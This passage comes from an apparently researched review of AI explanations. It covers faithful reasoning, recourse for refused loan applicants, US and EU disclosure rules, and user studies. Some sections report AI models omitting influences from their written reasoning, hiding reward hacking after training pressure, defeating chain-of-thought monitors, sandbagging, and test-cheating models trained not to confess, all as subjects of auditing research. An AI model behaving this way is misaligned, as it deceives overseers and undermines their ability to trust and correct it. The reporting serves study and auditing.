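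The argument from compression, that models leave the hint out for brevity, has weaker support. Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 chains per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model at k = 16 and stayed below 0.5 for the other two. They see the steady rise as evidence of compression, but this measure can never fall as k grows. If 16 of the 128 chains mention the hint, the chance is 12.5% for one chain and about 90% for 16, whatever the reason the other 112 omit it. They also see the nearly flat curves for the other hints as evidence, but a mention rate close to zero would produce a flat curve too. The measure is also of limited relevance to an applicant, who gets only one explanation.

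Lack of room can't account for the Anthropic results either, since the chains that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it.

Training can also produce omissions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high grade without doing the task as intended. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage about it from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

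Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts, or "hacking", appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, a serious increase for anybody relying on the written reasoning.

In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty the likely cause. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava warn of the opposite risk, that developers could train models to mention planted hints, which would raise scores on the hint test without making explanations more accurate about anything else.

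### Predicting the model's other answers

*Do Models Explain Themselves?*, a 2023 paper, proposed counterfactual simulatability as a way to test whether an incomplete explanation is complete enough to use. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, and then either predicts the model's answers to related questions or declines to predict. Precision is the share of predictions that match the model's actual answers.

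*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says dolphins swim because "all aquatic animals swim". A reader would then expect the model to say that starfish swim too. If it says they don't, its explanation has misled the reader, even though its answer about dolphins was right.

A vague explanation can score higher on precision than an informative one. Suppose a reader is told that the applicant's debt was "too high for her income" and then sees ten other applications. The reader feels able to predict eight of the decisions and gets six right, so the precision is 0.75. An explanation that her finances "do not meet our standards" might support only one prediction, about somebody much poorer, and if that one is right, the precision is 1. The 2023 paper therefore also measures generality, which requires an explanation to be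 informative about unseen questions.

The choice of related questions matters as much as the choice of altered inputs did for infidelity. If the ten other files are from different applicants and none contains a manager's note, the test can't reveal that the note decided the first case. But if the next file is the same applicant's without the note, the reader will predict a refusal, and the model's approval will show that its explanation left out the note. Simulatability can therefore supplement a hint test but not replace it.

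A reader may also predict well without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore runs its experiment in two phases, with both people and language models as readers, to test whether predictions improve once the explanation is visible. Predictions of longer outputs need a looser standard of success. A reader who sees the explanation that a news summary "should include the key event" can predict that a summary about the 2024 Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not the exact wording.

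### Rewording the question

Differences in wording are a poor measure of how stable written explanations are, because two texts can give the same reason in different sentences or reach opposite conclusions in nearly the same ones. An easier test is to reword the question so that the expected change in the answer is known, then check whether the explanations are consistent with each other.

Conmy and colleagues asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). Models sometimes answered yes to both, or no to both, and wrote a coherent argument each time. The pattern was systematic, and preliminary evidence suggested that models were biased towards "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. The prompts contained no planted hints, which counters the objection that unfaithful reasoning is an artefact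 of contrived prompts.

The rates were much lower than in hint tests, reaching 13% for some production models but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking switched on. These two models also omitted most hints in the Anthropic study. The results are compatible because the hint test counts only cases in which a hint has already changed the answer, and most ordinary questions contain no such influence. The low rates don't establish fidelity either, because a model with a consistent prejudice about X and Y would pass the test with invented arguments.

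Verbal explanations also vary between runs. In Zaman and Srivastava's samples, the same model given the same question and hint mentioned the hint in only some runs, even though it chose the hinted answer every time. Whether the bank's applicant learns about the manager's note could therefore depend on the random seed.

### Newer models

Comparisons within a single study suggest that models have improved somewhat at acknowledging what influenced their answers. In Young's test, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9% of the hints that changed its answers, up from 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%, up from 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Young also cites work by Feng and colleagues that found reasoning models substantially more faithful than other language models, at least for hints that appeal to a user's or expert's opinion.

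Progress is uneven. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest overall acknowledgment rate in Young's study, but acknowledged only 16.7% of the hints about its own supposed earlier answer. Tests that use hints pointing to wrong answers may also overstate how often models acknowledge hints. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that can build a sound argument for the hinted answer has less need to mention the hint.

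The newest commercial models are harder for outsiders to test, because users of many of them see only a summary of the reasoning. If a hint isn't mentioned, the summary may have left it out. Developers can read the full text, and Anthropic reports that the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 reflects its later behaviour well. This is evidence that the model does what it writes, but weaker evidence about why, since a plan can be accurate and still omit the cue that prompted it.

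Some newer models can also adapt their reasoning to avoid detection. According to thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, that model's chain of thought is readable by default, but the model can often defeat a monitor that reads it, although doing so makes it perform worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance fits the results of the editing tests. The model can answer an easy question without the written steps, so it can write almost anything, but it needs those steps to answer a hard one.

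## Can a person act on an explanation of a decision about them?

A refused applicant can act on an explanation only if it points to a change that she can make and that would get her approved. Even an accurate explanation may not point to such a change.

### Measures of recourse

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) defines recourse in terms of a person's goal, which may be a particular decision, a score that rises by a certain amount or a risk that falls by a certain percentage. An altered input counts as recourse if it achieves the goal, lies within some distance δ of the person's current input and respects any other limits on what the person can change. If no input meets all these conditions, no explanation can give the person recourse.

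Researchers judge a proposed change by several measures:

- **Validity** is whether the model gives the altered input the decision the person wants. Across many people, it is the share of proposed changes that succeed.
- **Distance** is how far the altered input lies from the original, often in a straight line.
- **Sparsity** is the number of features that change. Fewer is better, since each change takes effort.
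- **Feasibility** is whether the person can make the change at all. Nobody can change their birthplace, and age can only go up.
- **Realism** is whether the altered input resembles real cases. Papers often call this plausibility, but it has nothing to do with how convincing an explanation looks.
- **Cost** is the effort the person has to make, including the effects of one change on other features.

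A change can be valid and close to the original but impossible to make. Suppose the bank adds a term for age to its formula, −4 × (age in decades − 4). The refused applicant, with income 3 and debt 2, is 40 years old, so her score is still −1. Each of these changes would raise it to 0:

| Change | Distance | Features changed | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income up 0.07, debt down 0.10, age down 1.4 years | 0.19 | 3 | No |
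| Age down 2.5 years | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| Income up 0.15, debt down 0.23 | 0.28 | 2 | Perhaps |
| Debt down 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | If she has savings |
| Income up 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | If she can earn more |

The nearest counterfactual, in the first row, requires her to be younger, which is impossible. Changing the units doesn't solve the problem. If the bank recorded age in years instead of decades, the nearest counterfactual would still require her to be younger, though only by 11 days. The search has to keep age fixed or allow it only to increase.

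With age fixed, if she can move a distance of at most 0.3, she has to change both income and debt, because neither change alone is enough. If she can change only one of them, she has no recourse within that limit.

Realism needs a separate check because a search can combine individually feasible values in a way that no real applicant would, such as monthly repayments larger than the whole debt. Fokkema and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Laugel and colleagues, which found a high risk that counterfactuals lie far from any real data point. Such inputs are out-of-distribution, so the model's approval of one is weak evidence of how it would treat a real applicant.

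The required change is harder to calculate when changing one feature also changes another. Suppose the applicant takes a better-paid job but has to borrow for a car to get there, adding 0.4 to her debt for each extra unit of income. Each unit of income then raises her score by 2 − 3 × 0.4 = 0.8 instead of 2, so she needs 1.25 more units rather than 0.5. If the extra income instead lets her pay off debt at the same rate, each unit adds 3.2 points and she needs only 0.31. Fokkema and colleagues describe methods that account for such effects by recommending actions, such as taking a job, and using a causal model to predict how each action changes the features. The quality of these recommendations depends on the accuracy of the causal model.

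An attribution can also provide recourse, in a looser sense. Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution method recourse sensitive if its attributions point from the person's current input towards one that counts as recourse, whenever such an input exists. Their example comes from van Erven's attempts to get a Dutch railway card, when he could not work out why his photograph had failed the check. In their version, the check compares the average brightness of the person with that of the background, and the attribution shows which areas to lighten and which to darken.

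Only the direction matters in this definition. An attribution that amounts to "earn more and owe less" would meet it without showing the applicant how much more or less. Fokkema and colleagues prove that even this permissive requirement can conflict with stability.

### Attributions as recipes

A reader may use LIME and SHAP explanations to decide what to change, although the methods were not designed for that. *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, a 2021 paper, tests how well this works. It introduces LEAF, a software package for evaluating explanations, and a measure called prescriptivity, which treats an attribution as instructions for changing the decision.

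To turn SHAP's contributions into directions for change, LEAF divides each one by the difference between the person's value and the reference value. Under the bank's original formula, the refused applicant's contributions are −2 for income and −3 for debt. Dividing gives −2 / (3 − 4) = 2 per unit of income and −3 / (2 − 1) = −3 per unit of debt, so more income helps and more debt hurts. Anyone who read the original contributions as directions would tell her to reduce both.

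These numbers define a surrogate model g. The test then has three steps:

1. Find the nearest input x′ that lies exactly on the surrogate's decision boundary.
2. Run the real model f on x′.
3. Compare the two outputs.

prescriptivity = max(0, 1 − |f(x′) − g(x′)| / C)

C scales the result to between 0 and 1. For a probability with the boundary at 0.5, C is 0.5, so prescriptivity is 1 − 2 × |f(x′) − 0.5|. It is 1 if x′ lies on the model's own boundary, which is always true for the bank's formula because the surrogate and the formula are the same.

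The paper illustrates the measure with a fictional patient, a 49-year-old woman who smokes and whose heart risk a neural network puts at 0.81. The recipe from SHAP changes three features, including her systolic blood pressure, which drops from 235 to 125.5. The network's output for the altered patient is about 0.49, just below the boundary, so prescriptivity is about 0.98. This case was chosen because the recipe works well on it, but the score doesn't reflect how hard it is to nearly halve someone's blood pressure, or whether doing so would lower her real risk by as much as the network's output falls.

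Prescriptivity also differs from validity because it penalises overshooting the decision boundary as much as falling short of it. Suppose a bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.5. Changes that bring an applicant's probability to 0.52 score 0.96, although she is still refused. Changes that bring it to 0.30 score only 0.60, although she is comfortably approved. The measure shows how well an attribution locates the boundary, but an applicant needs to know whether she will be approved.

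In the main comparison, LEAF generated 50 explanations for each of 100 people in a dataset on drug use. Six types of model predicted whether someone was a frequent user of caffeine from ten features describing their personality. The results for SHAP line up with how accurate the models were:

| Model | Accuracy | SHAP as a recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 58.3% | Good |
| Logistic regression | 58.8% | Good |
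| Random forest | 78.8% | Moderate |
| Nearest neighbours | 82.8% | Poor |
| Neural network | 90.4% | Poor |
| Support vector classifier | 92.5% | Poor |

LIME needed more features than SHAP to give consistently good recipes for the simple models, and it did no better on the three most accurate models. Attributions therefore worked best as recipes for models whose formulas people could have read directly. Simple models aren't always less accurate, since logistic regression was among the most accurate models on a breast cancer dataset, at 98.6%. SHAP's advantage over LIME may not be general either. SHAP could compute its values exactly with only ten features, but on datasets with more features it had to sample and became unstable.

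Fidelity scores did not reliably predict which recipe would work. For one person in the drug data, LIME's surrogate had a local fidelity of 0.762, meaning it agreed fairly well with the model on nearby inputs. SHAP's surrogate had a local fidelity of only 0.375 but a higher prescriptivity. For this purpose, a surrogate's accuracy at the one point the person is trying to reach matters more than its agreement with the model all around her.

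The dataset also shows what the measure ignores. A recipe with perfect prescriptivity could consist of changing one's personality.

### Retraining and missed targets

A nearest counterfactual lies exactly on the boundary, so it leaves no room for error. The table above gives the combined change in income and debt rounded to two decimals. If the applicant reapplies with exactly those values, income 3.15 and debt 1.77, her score is 6.30 − 5.31 − 1 = −0.01, and the bank refuses her again.

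Larger errors are likely in practice. The bank may retrain its model while she is saving, she may fall slightly short of her target, or her other details may change. Here is the income she would need in different circumstances, assuming she aims to keep her debt at 2:

| What happens before she reapplies | Income needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 3.5 |
| The bank raises its threshold by 0.2 | 3.6 |
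| A year passes, under the formula that includes age | 3.7 |
| Her income ends up 0.1 below target and her debt 0.1 above | 3.75 |
| Retraining changes the weights to 1.9 and −3.1, and the threshold rises by 0.2 | 3.9 |

To be safe in the last case, she has to raise her income by 0.9 instead of 0.5. A lender could build such a margin into its advice, but some people will give up when they see the larger target, and if nothing changes, those who reach it will have done far more than they needed to.

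A margin is also less reliable for a complex model. In a weighted sum, more income always helps, but in a neural network, going further in the same direction can lead back to a refusal. Fokkema and colleagues note that searching for a counterfactual closely resembles searching for an adversarial example, an input altered to exploit a weakness in the model. If an approval depends on such a weakness, a retrained model may not share it.

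The retraining experiments described earlier are indirect evidence that this risk is real. Models with nearly the same accuracy gave some people different decisions, and someone who has only just crossed one model's decision boundary is especially likely to get a different decision from another. But those experiments did not test recommended changes, so they don't show how often such changes fail. A direct test would compute the recommended changes from one model, retrain it on newer data and count how many of the altered applications the new model approves. Repeating the count after adding small random errors to each change would measure how much approval depends on following the advice exactly.

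### What a US lender has to disclose

Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required lenders to give people the reasons for a refusal. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the "principal reasons". The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets this duty in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*.

The commentary puts fidelity ahead of plausibility. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

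Actionability gets much less protection. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so a notice may give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The bank could send the refused applicant a letter giving only the word "debt" as the reason, with no target. The lender must also disclose reasons she can only wait out, such as being a minor. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

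Lenders can also choose how to pick the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, which can give different answers. One compares the applicant, factor by factor, with people who only just passed. If those people have an average income of 2 and an average debt of 1, like the borderline applicant in an earlier example, debt is the only reason, because the refused applicant earns more than they do. The other method compares her with all applicants. If their average income is 5 and their average debt is 1.5, she is 4 points behind on income and 1.5 behind on debt, so income comes first. Both notices would comply, although income did not put her behind the people who only just passed.

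### When sharing credit hides the useful reason

Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo developed a more elaborate method, for which the bank later filed a patent application. The method groups related features into factors and compares the applicant with an approved reference profile. It then divides the difference in score among the factors using Shapley values, which SHAP also uses and which average each factor's contribution over all orders in which the factors can be considered. The method reports the factors with the largest shares.

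Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which this method leaves out the factors that would help the applicant most if changed. The score is the log-odds of default, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together raise the log-odds by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency, or late payment, adds 3, and inquiries, which lenders make when someone applies for credit, add 2.5.

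Credit history and utilization share their joint effect equally, as the two multiplied features did in the first section, so each gets 2:

| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in log-odds if she corrects only this |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The shares add up to 9.5, the full difference between the applicant and the reference profile. A notice with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting utilization alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilization figure in her file is wrong, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

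The omission can determine whether she gets the loan. Suppose she needs the log-odds to fall by 6 to be approved. Correcting both factors in the notice would lower them by only 5.5, so she could do that and still be refused. Correcting utilization and delinquency would lower them by 7, which would be enough.

Ranking the factors by the right-hand column would not solve the problem. The notice would list credit history and utilization, but correcting both lowers the log-odds by only 4, because correcting either one already removes the whole effect. The best pair has one factor from the interaction and one from outside it, and no ranking of single factors is certain to find such a pair. Feasibility also matters, because she can pay down a credit card in a month but can't acquire a long credit history.

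Shanklin and colleagues also give the opposite case, a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. As in the earlier three-feature example, a method that considers one correction at a time would miss both factors, while Shapley values would at least alert the applicant to them. They therefore don't propose a replacement rule, but conclude that a lender using Shapley values should justify using a division of responsibility to choose which reasons people see.

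Listing four reasons in the notice would solve the problem in the example, because the model has only four factors. That would not work for a model with dozens of factors, but a lender could compute the best feasible combination of changes separately and send it with the principal reasons.

### US rules since 2025

The duty to give reasons is still in force, but the CFPB has withdrawn its guidance on applying it to complex models. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) stated that a lender could not excuse an inaccurate notice by saying its algorithm was too complicated to understand. It described the notices as meant to discourage discrimination and to help people improve their credit or correct mistakes. It also stated that explanation methods applied after the fact only approximate a model, and that lenders had to be able to validate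 the approximation, which came close to requiring a test of fidelity. A second CFPB circular (2023) added that lenders could not rely on the checklist in the agency's sample forms if the listed reasons did not accurately match the real ones.

In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, including both circulars. Its *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) calls the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but adds that the agency is reducing its enforcement to what statutes require. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor the official commentary changed. A lender that uses a neural network therefore still has to give accurate reasons, but has less official guidance on how to show that they are accurate.

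The CFPB then amended Regulation B itself in April 2026, effective July 21. According to the GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, the new rule covers disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants, and special credit programmes for particular groups. Shanklin and colleagues confirm that it left the notice requirements in place.

Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact as a violation, which affects what a notice can achieve. Disparate impact means that a policy disproportionately harms a protected group, even if the lender does not intentionally treat its members differently. The regulation still prohibits treating someone differently because of a protected characteristic. A notice could reveal such treatment, but only if the reasons it gives are faithful to how the lender made the decision.

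Civil rights and community groups have challenged the rule in two lawsuits. In the first, filed in May 2026, the court has scheduled written arguments until January 12, 2027, as Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports. The second followed in October. The amended rule was still in effect on November 8, according to Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB’s Regulation B Amendments* (2026). Both suits are about the three amended subjects, so neither directly threatens the right to receive reasons.

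### Explanations under EU law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice interpreted that phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. In that case, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

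According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company has to describe to the customer the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that he can understand which of his data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to tell him how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

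The formula 2 × income − 3 × debt − 1 would therefore not be enough by itself for the refused applicant. A better answer would be that the bank used her income and debt, that debt counted against her, and that it would have approved her with an income of 3.5. This is more useful than a US notice with the single word "debt". But the Court only called such information potentially appropriate, and its summary does not require that she be able to achieve the changes described.

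A company can't claim trade secrets to avoid giving any explanation. It has to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation, including for decisions in which a person makes the final choice using an AI system's output. Someone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, and it does not expressly require a counterfactual.

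It is unclear whether Article 86 has any practical effect yet. In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act and postponed its main rules for these high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the postponement covers sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on this reading it was not postponed and has applied since the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026.

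However, section 1 of Chapter III contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply, so Article 86 does not yet cover anything. An applicant could reply that the article refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring. Until a court settles the point, she has a stronger claim under the GDPR, at least if the decision about her was fully automated.

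## Do explanations help users, developers and auditors do better?

A law that requires a bank to explain its decisions doesn't ensure that the explanations are useful. An explanation is useful to people who do better with it than without it. Measuring this requires a comparison group that gets no explanation or uses a simpler tool. For example, if loan officers who see explanations decide 82 out of 100 cases correctly, researchers can't tell whether the explanations helped until they measure how the officers do without them.

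### How much fidelity do people need?

Researchers usually assume that people learn more from explanations with higher fidelity. Earlier studies of this link mostly compared explanation methods, whose heat maps also differed in appearance and complexity. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) kept the look of the heat maps constant and varied only their accuracy.

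In one study, 200 people with at least a bachelor's degree did a forward simulation task. They saw curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random zigzag of 200 points with a hidden feature 30 points wide, either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). A heat map showed which part of the curve had determined the class. After 20 practice curves with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer for 20 more without feedback.

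The experiment used no real AI model. Baer and colleagues set the rule themselves, so they knew the correct explanation and could slide the highlighted region off the feature by an exact amount. Each participant saw heat maps of only one accuracy level:

| Overlap between highlight and feature | Participants | Mean accuracy of predictions | Participants who could name the real pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
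| 100% | 51 | .690 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | 2 |

Guessing would give an average accuracy of .500. Accuracy was 14.6 percentage points lower with heat maps at 70% overlap than with fully correct ones, and 16.5 points lower at 55%. The difference between 70% and 55% was not meaningful, since the data rule out a further loss of 10 points or more.

The step from 100% to 85% was inconclusive. Accuracy fell by 6.6 points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. Scores in the 100% group also varied more than Baer and colleagues had planned for, which made a difference of this size hard to confirm.

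They interpret the results as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%. But accuracy at 70% was already close to guessing, so it may have levelled off below that point simply because it had little room to fall. The type of error may matter too. A highlight that slides off a peak shows mostly one side of it, which looks like a slope and can look the same as one side of a valley. Other types of error might be less harmful or more harmful.

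The averages hide a split between participants. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people scored at least .8, while many of the others stayed near chance. With heat maps at 70% or 55% correctness, nobody scored above .75. Of the 23 high scorers, only 12 could say what the AI was looking for, and nine described the wrong pattern. Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. In the 55% group, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59% in the group with fully correct heat maps.

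Every group had a heat map. The study therefore measures the cost of errors in an explanation but not the benefit of having one.

### Explanations with nothing in them

A placebic explanation sounds like an explanation but adds no information. The term comes from a 1978 study by Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept empty excuses for small inconveniences. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared placebic explanations with useful ones and with no explanation.

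Their 189 participants had to choose the age at which hypothetical people should start drawing Social Security, the US public pension, to collect the most money over their lives. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best age after each. One group got nothing more. A second group got placebic text, for example that filing at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. A third learned the reason, for example that someone who will live long should file later because the monthly payments are then larger. All three groups then took a test without explanations:

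| Explanation during practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 years |
| Placebic | 3.05 years |
| Useful | 2.52 years |

The useful explanations worked clearly better than the placebic ones. Their advantage over no explanation was about four months, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Their advantage in bonus payments, which rewarded only answers within four years of the best age, was significant (p = 0.04). The gain over no explanation is therefore modest and a little uncertain, and it would have looked firmer in a study that compared useful explanations only with placebic ones.

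Participants were equally satisfied with the AI agent whether its explanations were useful or placebic, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the difference. Participants who did well on the test tended to rate the practice session higher.

Empty ("placebic") explanations can also affect trust. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Eiband and colleagues in which empty explanations raised trust in a recommendation system as much as real ones did. In another study, by Pias and colleagues, people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave empty explanations than when it gave none.

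### Following bad advice

More agreement with an AI does not mean better decisions. Over-reliance means following an AI's advice even when it is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a loan officer good advice in 80 cases out of 100:

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 70 + 12 = 82 |
| With explanations | 78 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78 + 4 = 82 |

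The officer makes 82 correct decisions with or without explanations, but with them she accepts twice as much bad advice. If the bad advice mostly concerns one group of applicants, that group is worse off. A study that reports only overall accuracy, or only how often people accept the advice, would not show this.

Several studies that Baer and colleagues review found that explanations made people follow an AI more often whether or not it was right, while others found that explanations reduced over-reliance. Incorrect explanations are more consistently harmful. In a study by Morrison and colleagues, they made people worse at identifying birds, especially non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues found that people who had worked with incorrect explanations also did worse when they later did the task on their own.

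### Do explanations reveal faults to developers?

Developers want explanations to reveal faults that ordinary testing misses. Explanations did this for the newsgroup classifier that relied on the word "Posting", but experiments with deliberately faulty models have been less encouraging.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, trained a network to tell birds from dogs after pasting every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then classified bare backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned to rely on the background. Attributions highlighted the background, but they were little help with a second fault, wrong labels on 10% of the training images. A mislabelled image got nearly the same attribution as when the network had trained on the correct label.

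The same study asked 54 people to act as testers for a company selling animal classifiers. They saw predictions and attributions for dog breeds and rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend each classifier. With plain gradients or SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both. Participants rejected a classifier trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because its predictions were visibly wrong.

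Those testers might at least have recognised the fault, because a background is easy to see. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when nobody knows what to look for, in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to a clean image switched its answer to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

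The study's 200 participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or, in a control condition, only the predictions. The researchers warned one group about possible false signals but not the other. Only one explanation method, TCAV, helped people detect the fault, and only when they had been warned and the signal was visible. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined, so a developer has to suspect the hospital tag before using TCAV to confirm it. Attributions also raised false alarms by suggesting that normal models relied on signals they did not use.

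*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful. It argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown signals, and offers a score for comparing them. But a difference between explanations helps a developer only if she notices it and knows what it means, and checking that requires a test with people.

### Training on the explanation

Some developers use explanations to correct a model as well as to inspect it. In explanation-guided training, people mark the part of each input that should matter, and the training procedure minimises

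prediction error + λ × explanation error

The explanation error is the mismatch between the model's explanation and the marked region, and λ sets how much it counts. The hope is that a model whose explanations match the marked region also makes its predictions for the right reasons.

Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested this on pictures of clothes pasted onto photographic backgrounds. As a shortcut, they added a coloured square in the corner, a matching type of background or a tint over the whole picture. In the hardest cases, the shortcut appeared with the correct class in 95% of the training pictures. They then measured accuracy on pictures where it appeared at random.

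Two of the training methods that Dembinsky and colleagues used moved up to 14 percentage points more of the attribution onto the marked garment, on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. A simpler technique, training on pictures with everything except the garment masked out, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It needs the marked regions but no explanation method. Both accuracy gains are somewhat overstated, because Dembinsky and colleagues chose λ using the same accuracy results that they report.

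Neither approach reliably improved fidelity, measured by altering features in order of importance. When the backgrounds were most misleading, training on masked pictures raised accuracy and made the network rely less on the background, but fidelity fell for all six explanation methods.

A combination of the methods had a similar result when a coloured square revealed the class. The network became more accurate and the heat maps moved onto the garment, but their fidelity fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the heat maps had shifted towards the garment more than the network's behaviour had. A developer who checked only the heat maps would think the fault was gone. The untreated network's heat maps could have high fidelity because they pointed at the square, and they would have been more useful to her.

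### Looking for planted flaws in language models

Auditors have the hardest version of this problem, because they don't know whether there is a flaw to find. Researchers test auditors by planting a flaw. In a 2025 study at Anthropic, four teams investigated a language model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit the system that graded its answers. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the teams found it. The teams could use several techniques, including sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal numerical values into features.

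Four teams are too few to measure what each technique contributed, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) acknowledges the same limits. In that game, a single team examined ten models for sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The researchers used several promising techniques, including sparse autoencoders, only after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging.

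*AuditBench* replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit as often as needed. Sheshadri and colleagues gave 56 copies of a language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the copies not to confess. The agent investigated each copy 16 times with each set of tools, then made ten guesses, and one correct guess was enough. These are some of the success rates:

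| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus answers whose opening words a helper model had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal values meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

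The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. On models with stronger training against confessing, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Comparing an interpretability tool with chat alone is not enough, because it can beat chat and still do much worse than other tools. For one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat, eight with sparse autoencoders, and 15 with each of the two tools in the table that use a helper model.

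The agent also failed to use helpful evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduced the expected test results. Its sparse autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a gap between tool and agent. Their agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might close some of the gap.

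### Planted flaws and natural ones

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily a tool can find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to show one of three harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that the quirk appeared about equally often with each.

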